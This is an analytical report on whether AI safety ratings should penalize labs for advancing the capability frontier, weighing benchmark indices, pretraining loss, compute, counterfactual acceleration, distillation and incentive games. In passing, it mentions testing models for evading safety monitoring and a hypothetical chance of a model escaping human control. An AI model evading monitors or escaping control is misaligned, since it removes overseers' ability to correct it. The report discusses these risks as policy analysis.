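The measure also depends on who releases first. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 with a score of 152.03, which added nothing to its total because Gemini 3 Pro was already out with a higher score. If OpenAI had released it just over three weeks earlier, the day before Gemini 3 Pro, it would have contributed 1.70 points and Gemini 3 Pro only 1.96. OpenAI would then have had the larger total for the half-year, with 3.28 points, even though both companies would have built the same models. Release order matters even more in a tie, because the formula would attribute the whole advance to whichever model came out first. In October 2026,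 *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra together at the top with 169.

Slowing down may not improve a company's rating. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. If the eventual release is also six weeks late, the delay won't change Anthropic's total unless a rival raises the record in the meantime or the release slips into the next rating period. To reward delay, a rater would have to divide the points by the time they took or credit announced delays separately.

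Catching up also carries no penalty. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, nine points above the company's Gemini 3.8 Flash from early September. Astra had already scored higher, so Argon's contribution was zero, even though a third company close behind the leaders may well put pressure on them. Release dates can also be ambiguous, since partners got Argon on September 30 and the public got it on October 13.

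Narrower versions of the index can reverse the ranking even if the dates stay the same. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If Fable 5.1 was the best earlier model on both measures, Astra raised the overall frontier by two points and did not raise the software frontier. A rater who worries mainly about AI automating AI research might care more about software than about mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170.

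A model's score can also change after its release, because any new test result feeds into the joint estimate. Mantell and Stewart scored Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, both higher than in Lee's comparison, and the gap between the two models had grown from two points to three. A rater would need to freeze the scores on a fixed date or accept that last year's penalties might change.

### How large the errors are

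The biggest step of 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro's, which scored 3.66 points above GPT-5 Pro. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.54 to 158.38, almost twice as wide as the step. Measured from GPT-5 Pro's central estimate, Gemini 3 Pro's lead could have been anywhere from 1.21 to 8.05 points. At 14 points a year, that is between one month and nearly seven, with a best estimate of about three. GPT-5 Pro's interval reached 152.54, so the two intervals overlapped.

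The order of two models can be clear even when their intervals overlap, because the models often take many of the same tests, and an error that affects both scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index that lets Epoch compare models directly and gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A rater should use the uncertainty in the gap between the new model and the old record, and perhaps count a contribution only when the new model was very probably better.

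Without such a rule, the formula would punish companies for releasing often. If a company releases five models of equal ability, chance will push some of their scores up and others down. Low scores have no effect, but a high one may count as a new record. A company that releases only one such model has fewer chances to set a record by luck.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Loss can be measured without benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. To measure loss, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92,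 and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information, which is why Pachocki's proposal uses the two terms interchangeably.

A company can measure a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI's record of loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, plotted by release date and tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to this record. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

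Others doubt that the bend means what it seems to. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures might not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the shape without assuming an artifact. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall largely reflects that backlog, and a rater who extrapolated from it would overestimate OpenAI's lasting pace.

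The acceleration also appears at different times in the index and the loss record. The index sped up in 2024, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss then began to fall steeply in 2026, without a matching break in the index. On December 5, 2026, METR researchers suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens, which would affect benchmark results but not loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports. A rater using loss would have penalized OpenAI in 2025 for little besides GPT-4.5, although the company's other releases that year accounted for more than half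 of the frontier's rise on the index.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

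The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the figures. Epoch's public scores from 2025 provide a partial check on these figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch's public index |
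|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024 update) | nearly equal | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The two indexes aren't strictly comparable. According to an unofficial reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. But both show large gains with hardly any change in loss, so Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

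GPT-4.5 shows how much a rating could depend on the choice of measure. Its loss was well below o3's, so a penalty for lowering loss would have been larger for GPT-4.5 than for o3. But GPT-4.5 did not raise the top score on the public index when it came out in February 2025, because o1 already scored five points higher. Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

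The second drawback is that a developer can shift the figure by changing the training mix or the test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company training a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite, and by this measure it would be the worst model ever made. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. It could also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company switched to predicting several tokens at a time. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

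Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A rating that penalized lower loss would create the same incentive. The index doesn't have this particular problem, since it measures finished models.

A more basic problem for a rating is that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Loss therefore can't supply the best earlier score of any developer, which the contribution formula requires. At most, the published records show how fast each company is improving on its own earlier results.

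Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the frontier companies. This probably wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the test set could favor whichever company's training data happened to resemble it. Patel and Han (2026) faced a similar issue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, for which they trained small models with every combination of yearly training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on simple benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data.

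Pachocki acknowledged that labs are hard to compare, and he listed three other problems with the measure. It misses advances outside pretraining, it isn't tied to any test of what a model can do, and nobody knows how low loss can go. This last problem makes it hard to judge how much a further drop is worth. If loss is already close to its minimum, a small drop might be most of the improvement that is left.

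### Computing power and research speed

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at least has a clear unit. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. But companies rarely disclose it, and outsiders' estimates can be far off. According to Faisal, Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders have long overestimated the compute needed to train the biggest models. A penalty based on those estimates would have been too high for Anthropic.

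Even accurate figures for training compute would leave out much of the progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If so, better methods contribute slightly more than the fivefold annual growth in compute does, and a rater who looked only at compute would miss more than half of the advance. The sixfold figure relies on estimates of training compute, so if outsiders have generally overestimated the compute of recent models, the true gain in efficiency is even larger.

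Much of that efficiency may come from improvements that outsiders cannot count. At the small scale Patel and Han tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of 10^26, so the split could be quite different at the frontier. But a company that quietly assembled better data could advance the frontier a long way without using unusual amounts of compute.

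Kaplan suggests using several measures rather than a single limit on loss. Finished models' capability would be tracked with something like the Epoch index, models would be tested directly for whether they can evade safety monitoring, and the amount that AI is speeding up AI research would be measured. The capability score would be the most useful of these for calculating a lab's frontier contribution. The ability to evade monitoring matters more to a rating of danger than to one of speed.

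The third measure could give the earliest warning. If AI tools doubled the speed of a company's research, the effect would appear inside the company before it appeared in a public model. This measure would also be the hardest to publish. When METR assessed research acceleration inside Anthropic in October 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A rater that demanded full disclosure might therefore contribute to the acceleration it was trying to discourage.

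### What a point is worth

Even perfect test results wouldn't give the index a natural unit, because the distances between models come partly from the S-shaped curve in the formula. Under that curve, going from 27% to 50% on any benchmark takes the same increase in ability as going from 50% to 73%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in almost the same order, but space them differently.

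The choice of benchmarks affects the spacing too. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could reflect a change in the tests. METR's time horizon is also based mainly on software tasks, so its agreement with the index isn't fully independent confirmation.

The choice of scale matters for a penalty because the formula adds up distances. If what people care about doubles with every five points on the index, recalculating the 2025 contributions on that scale leaves the models in the same order. But OpenAI's share of the frontier's rise falls from 54% to 44% and Google DeepMind's grows from 46% to 56%, so Google DeepMind gets the larger penalty instead of OpenAI. There is no way to tell from the benchmark results which scale is right. Doubling every five points is an invented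 example, but a reasonable one, since METR's time horizon also grows roughly exponentially while the index rises in roughly straight lines.

Practice grades have no natural unit either, as a defender of the penalty could point out. Nobody has shown that moving from a D to a C in the AI Safety Index is worth as much as moving from a B to an A, yet the Future of Life Institute averages the grades as if it were. This is a fair objection to scoring practices numerically but not frontier contributions. It doesn't justify reporting a frontier contribution to two decimal places, or subtracting it from a practice grade, which would require deciding how many points of safety offset one point of capability.

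Calendar time would be a better unit. For each record, a rater could count the days until another developer matched it, which requires knowing only how the scores rank. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar comparison for cybersecurity, in which the best publicly downloadable model was about six to seven months behind the best closed models.

On the 2025 scores, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead of every rival for 7 days and OpenAI's o3-pro for 161 days, though they contributed almost the same number of points (1.75 and 1.99). Counting days would therefore distinguish an advance that a competitor was about to make anyway from one that took the others months to match. The rater would have to wait for a rival to catch up before giving a final figure, and none had matched Gemini 3 Pro when the data ended in mid-December.

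Small errors in capability scores could still greatly change the measured length of a lab's lead. By Epoch's scores, xAI's Grok 4 overtook OpenAI's o3 after 84 days, but by only 0.66 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If Grok 4 was slightly weaker than o3, no rival matched o3 until Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's lead lasted 216 days. A rater would do better to publish a range, or a broad category such as "under three months". Even an accurate count of days wouldn't directly measure acceleration, which also depends on what would have happened without the lab's model.

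## Estimating what would have happened without the lab

A leading lab changes how fast other labs move, so a lab that reaches a capability three months before anyone else may have brought it forward by more than three months, or by less.

### How one lab changes another's timing

Publishing a method is the most visible way to speed up a rival, and this is what Ellen complains about with the scaling-laws paper. But a lab can also help its rivals by proving that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although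 little about it was public.

Rivals can also learn from the finished model through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is often much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

Success also attracts money and puts competitors under pressure to respond. ChatGPT's success persuaded Google's leaders to fund large language models properly. Baidu gave up its policy of keeping its models closed and cited DeepSeek's open release as a reason. Amodei (2026) believes in a race to the top, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he concedes that this pressure applies to his own company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

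Staff and chips have the opposite effect, since a rival cannot use those the leader has taken. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Without Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would probably be running some of the chips Anthropic uses. Others would not have been made, because demand on that scale leads manufacturers to produce more.

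### One public record, several answers

Suppose a lab reaches some level of capability on March 1, and its only serious rival gets there on June 1. If the leader neither helped nor hindered the rival, it brought the level forward by three months. Otherwise:

acceleration = observed lead + time the leader saved the rival − time the leader cost the rival

| How the leader affected the rival | Rival's date without the leader | Acceleration |
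|---|---|---|
| No effect | June 1 | 3 months |
| Its methods saved the rival four months | October 1 | 7 months |
| Its staff and chips would have saved the rival two months | April 1 | 1 month |
| Both of these effects | August 1 | 5 months |
| Its staff and chips would have saved the rival four months | February 1 | −1 month |

The public record is the same in every row. In the last row, the leader delayed the capability by a month because it tied up people and machines that a rival would have used better. Other developers also affect the estimate. If a third lab reached the level on July 1 without relying on the leader's work, the seven months in the second row would fall to four.

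The estimate also depends on which change the rater imagines. The lab's staff and chips matter only if the rater imagines that the lab never existed, because a lab that had merely waited would still have employed the same people and rented the same machines. Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing today's risk with the risk in a world without the company. That is the right comparison for deciding whether Anthropic should have been founded, but a rater who wants to influence its next release should ask what would happen if Anthropic held that release back.

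### What the lags show

The top developers' models perform similarly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their March 2026 scores on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

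Gaps between countries are wider. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail frontier models by an estimated four to ten months, depending on the measure. Epoch AI put the lag at four months between January and May 2026, counting an open model as level with an older frontier model unless the older one was significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher. The average gap on the capability index was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers of open models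 tune them harder to the public tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking and related skills. All these figures probably understate the lag behind the strongest existing models, since leading labs don't release everything they build.

A lag measures how long the leader had a capability to itself. It doesn't put an upper limit on how much sooner the capability was developed because of the leader. A follower four months behind might have been working independently and about to develop the capability anyway, or it might have spent those months copying the leader.

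Changes of leader are more informative. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the record from each other in 2025, so neither can have been simply following the other. No Chinese lab has held the record since 2023, which could be because Chinese labs depend on American ones or just because they have fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

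The followers have also kept up as the frontier sped up. In 2024, the frontier began to rise more than twice as fast. Open models would have fallen further behind if they hadn't sped up too, but Epoch AI describes their lag as roughly constant. Perhaps the leaders' progress helped the followers, or perhaps everyone benefited from the same new techniques and better chips.

### How much distillation explains

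Distillation is the route with the most evidence, largely because the companies being copied have started to measure it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

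Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the total for the four companies at more than 44.8 million exchanges and stresses that the counts are Anthropic's own. China's commerce ministry calls the American allegations groundless and says developers everywhere use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

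Chinese researchers have described some of this work openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

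Sources disagree about how much this helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic says Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it wants limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress doesn't mean those limits are useless.

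The timing doesn't settle the argument. By SCSP's rough reading of Epoch AI's chart, the Chinese frontier was 26 points behind the American one in September 2023, three behind in January 2025, and nine behind in November 2025. The gap was narrowest more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't separate what Chinese labs copied from what they worked out themselves.

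Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation could cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, though not enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage. Suppose it cuts the compute needed to a third. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods already reduce the compute needed about sixfold a year, so a lab with a fixed supply of chips would wait about seven months for the same saving. If its compute also grew fivefold a year, it would wait about four months for an equivalent gain. The help from distillation, which a rater can't see, could therefore be as large as the lag the rater observes.

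Even with a precise figure for the time saved, a rater would have to decide how much of it to count against Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs got access by fraud. If MiniMax saved four months that way, Anthropic's work helped cause the saving, but few people would want to mark Anthropic down for all of it. A rater could more reasonably grade how well a lab protects its models from copying, which is a safety practice.

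### "A rival would have done it anyway"

OpenAI's early leaders used this defense for scaling up GPT-3, and companies have since written versions of it into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add to that already posed by competitors' models. A company using this reasoning could weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a comparable model with weaker ones.

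Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. Under the October 2024 version, it might lower them whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI set more conditions for lowering its own safeguards. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

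These clauses concern safeguards rather than speed, but the reasoning is the same. The company compares the world in which it acts with one in which a competitor has already acted, and finds little difference. To make that comparison honestly, it has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add no meaningful risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it couldn't say for certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold, let alone a competitor's.

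A second dangerous model still adds risk. Two poorly protected models reach more people than one. A terrorist who doesn't know about an obscure model that would help may well have heard of a famous one. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is just under 2%.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem because, if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, though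 the policy says this situation has not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Anthropic published the new policy one day after its post on distillation, and the two are hard to reconcile. If Chinese labs' progress depends heavily on copying American models, a pause at the American frontier would slow those labs too. The defense that competitors would have advanced anyway is stronger for OpenAI and Google, which have the chips to continue without Anthropic and a record of independent advances.

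Estimating each lab's effect separately can leave most of the acceleration unattributed. For example, three labs might reach a dangerous capability on June 1, June 11 and June 21, when without all three the next developer would have reached it two years after June 1. The first lab can truthfully say that it brought the capability forward by only ten days, and the other two can truthfully say that they didn't change the date at all. These estimates account for ten days of the two years, leaving 720 days for which no lab is held responsible.

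Williams and colleagues describe a similar case in law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

A rater could also divide the whole two years among the three labs. Any of them could have supplied the last 710 days, so each gets a third of those. The first two labs split the next ten days, and the first lab gets the ten that only it supplied. Their shares are about 252, 242 and 237 days. Economists call these shares Shapley values, and usefully, they add up to the real total. But the rater still has to guess the two-year total. The score would also exaggerate what one lab can do alone, since by quitting, the first lab could escape a penalty for 252 days of acceleration while gaining the world only ten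 days.

So a lab can be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even if it and other labs could achieve a lot by stopping together. Anthropic's policy includes promises to follow its stricter recommendations whenever it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A lab that sincerely believes its rivals are the only obstacle should find it easy to make such a promise. If it has refused, a rater could reasonably be more skeptical of its claim that stopping alone would achieve little.

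### What happened with forest carbon credits

Carbon markets already pay people according to a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Under REDD+, a scheme for reducing emissions from deforestation, a project protects a forest and sells credits for the carbon that would otherwise have been emitted. The number of credits depends on a baseline, a prediction of how much forest would have been lost without the project. If the baseline is 1,000 hectares and the area loses 300, the project gets credit for saving 700 hectares. But if similar unprotected forest nearby lost only 400, the project really saved 100.

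West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, checked 26 forest conservation offset projects in six countries on three continents. They compared each project area with a synthetic control, a mixture of unprotected areas weighted so that its history before the project resembled the project area's own, and looked at how the two diverged afterwards. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had saved much less than they claimed. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that only 18 of the 26 had published enough about their baselines for the researchers to focus on them.

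Verra, which certifies such projects, hosted a reply, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*. It calls the study's conclusions unreliable and objects that the study left out two of its 26 projects and covered a small part of the 93 then registered. The sample was small, but Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. The title of their paper, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, states a similar but slightly more favorable conclusion.

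The developer of a forest carbon-offset project earns more if the baseline assumes the forest would soon have been lost. Similarly, a lab would face a smaller penalty for acceleration if the baseline assumed its rivals were about to make the same advance. The lab would also know more about its rivals' progress than the rater would, because it has hired many of their former employees.

The forest researchers could compare a protected forest with similar land that the project had hardly touched. The rater would have no such control, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and each reacts to the others within weeks or days.

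### Claims that someone could check

A rater could publish a range and state the assumption behind each end. In the invented example, the rater could honestly write "one to seven months, depending on how much the rival relied on the leader." Such ranges would be nearly useless for ranking, because those of most leading labs would overlap. A cautious rater might count only the low end, but the low end would often be zero.

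Forecasters could narrow the range. Before a release, a panel would predict when each rival will reach a given level, and the rater could later score those predictions against the real dates. The rater could not score predictions about a world without the lab, but could give them some weight if they came from forecasters who had predicted the real dates well. The rater could also ask the panel again just after the release. If the expected date for a rival moved from October to July, part of that three-month shift would be the panel's estimate of how much the release sped up the rival, and part would come from the forecasters learning that the problem was easier than they thought.

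Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model could help test whether its pace drives its competitors'. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is unhappy with progress on safety by January. If competitors also slow down, that would suggest Anthropic's pace had been driving theirs, while releases on schedule would support the view that they would have moved as fast without Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, which is at least weak evidence that investors don't always punish a lab for waiting.

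The delay has serious flaws as an experiment. Competitors keep their planned dates secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a release is late. Six weeks is also well within normal variation, since the gaps between record-setting models in 2025 ran from one week to almost nine. Reports differ on whether Anthropic delayed the model's release, as Johnson and Nolan describe, or the start of pretraining, as Faisal describes. If Anthropic delayed only the release, it could still use the model internally, and its research might hardly slow down.

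Testing a single route, such as copying, might work better. Anthropic says that MiniMax targeted Claude's coding and tool use. If MiniMax's next model improved much more at those tasks than at others, and the improvement faded after Anthropic closed the accounts, a researcher could estimate how much the copying helped. Anthropic would have to keep MiniMax cut off for long enough, which is difficult when resellers replace each banned account with a new one.

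## Whether a penalty would reward slower and less careful developers

Penalizing labs for advancing the frontier could make AI more dangerous, even if a rater could measure each lab's contribution exactly and knew what would have happened without it. A lab that was behind would score well however careless it was. And a low grade hurts only a company that cares about its reputation, so the penalty might slow the companies that take safety most seriously while the others carried on.

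Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made the second point in response to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace. Shah expected attempts to slow AI down to "disproportionately penalize safety-conscious actors". His example was a public campaign that led to limits on computing power for AGI companies. The limits might apply to companies that have AGI safety teams but not to those that doubt AGI is coming and say they are only building powerful tools. Mistral, whose chief executive doesn't believe in AGI, would have a good chance of avoiding the limits.

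Shah's example involves legal limits, which are much harder to ignore than a rating. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that badly designed regulation could work like an "honor system", in which the people most worried about the risks leave AI development and less worried people race ahead. A rating that works only through reputation is closer to an honor system than almost any law is.

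The companies with the worst grades in the Future of Life Institute's index seem to be the least likely to change their behavior because of a grade. Answering the institute's survey is a rough sign that a company cares about its grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and took the top five places, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer and took the bottom four. This is partly because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators and gives a company a chance to show reviewers its good practices.

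The objection is strong at the moment because the developers that are behind also happen to be less careful. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic lead on capability and have the three highest practice scores, so a penalty for frontier contribution would fall mostly on them. This could change quickly, since xAI was already close behind Anthropic on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. If xAI took the lead, the same penalty would fall on one of the least careful companies in the index.

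### How small a penalty would reorder the index

Suppose that Anthropic alone advances the frontier by six points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the rater takes w grade points off its overall score for each one:

adjusted score = 2.66 − 6w

The six-point total is invented but plausible for a year, since OpenAI contributed 6.30 points in 2025. Anthropic falls below Meta when w exceeds (2.66 − 1.32)/6 = 0.22, and below xAI when w exceeds (2.66 − 0.65)/6 = 0.34.

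| Company | Practice score | Anthropic falls below it once w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.11 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.39 |

These numbers are small, given that a B+ and a B are 0.3 apart on the institute's scale. If each point of capability lowered a lab's score by 0.3, Anthropic would score 0.86 and drop from first place to sixth, just behind Alibaba Cloud, which has no published safety framework. A slightly heavier penalty would put Anthropic behind xAI, where the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

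The penalty would also let Anthropic improve its grade by holding back capability. At 0.3 per point, holding back all six points would be worth 1.8 grade points, while raising its practices by a full letter in every domain would be worth 1.0. Someone who thinks speed is the main danger might be happy with that. But xAI's incentives wouldn't change, because it could make its models far more capable without being penalized, as long as they stayed below the record.

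A rating could show a lab's contribution to frontier acceleration beside its practice grade instead of subtracting it. This would keep the penalty from lowering a more careful lab's grade, but readers would still see a black mark next to that lab and none next to the careless one.

### Whether it matters if a careful lab falls behind

The objection assumes that the world is safer when careful companies lead. One argument for this, from a discussion of *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, is that safety research probably gets more productive as systems approach AGI. A leader slowed by regulation would have less time for that work before the runner-up catches up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises a related worry about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes, but that worry is about international restraint, which would limit development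 far more than a bad grade would.

Grace doubts that racing is clearly the right response even to a reckless rival. In one of her examples, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival puts everything into capabilities. A careful developer would have a 50% chance of finishing first if it also ignored safety, and no chance if it put everything into safety. But the rival would get half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work. Under these assumptions, the careful developer should spend as much as it can on safety, because making the rival's system half safe does more good than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

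Grace says that models like this one probably aren't very good, and the answer depends on how much safety work companies adopt. A company that dismisses the risks may not read the research, let alone pay to use it.

A simpler game in the same essay bears more directly on penalties that only one company feels. Two developers each decide whether to build, which costs 1 unit. A developer that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, unless building causes a disaster, in which case each loses 10 instead. With a 50% chance of disaster, each developer expects to lose 6 units if both build. One that stops while the other builds expects to lose 10, so neither wants to stop first. If both stop, they lose nothing, and neither has a reason to start again because a developer building alone expects to lose 1.

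A reputational penalty that only the careful developer feels will make that developer stop if the penalty is worth more than 4 units. The other developer is then better off stopping too, even though it doesn't care about the rating.

At a 20% chance of disaster, the same game turns out as Shah would fear. It takes a penalty of more than 7 units to stop the careful developer. The other developer then expects to gain 5 units by building alone, so it continues, and the chance of disaster is still 20%.

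So a penalty that binds one company can restrain both, but only if the other believes the danger is high. A company that thinks the risks are exaggerated will act as if it were in the 20% version, whatever the true figure. It might still slow down if it has been relying on the leader's published methods or copying the leader's models, because it will have less to copy.

### Three other scoring rules

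A rater could penalize companies for **any capability gain**, including catching up. Each new model would count against its developer by the amount it beat the developer's previous best, whether or not it set a record. This would favor strong companies whose progress has slowed, because challengers would need larger gains to catch up. If a careless company led, the rule would penalize a careful one for trying to overtake it. The easiest way to game the rule would be to release the strongest possible model just before scoring began, so that it counted as the baseline. A company could also launch its next model through a new subsidiary with no previous best.

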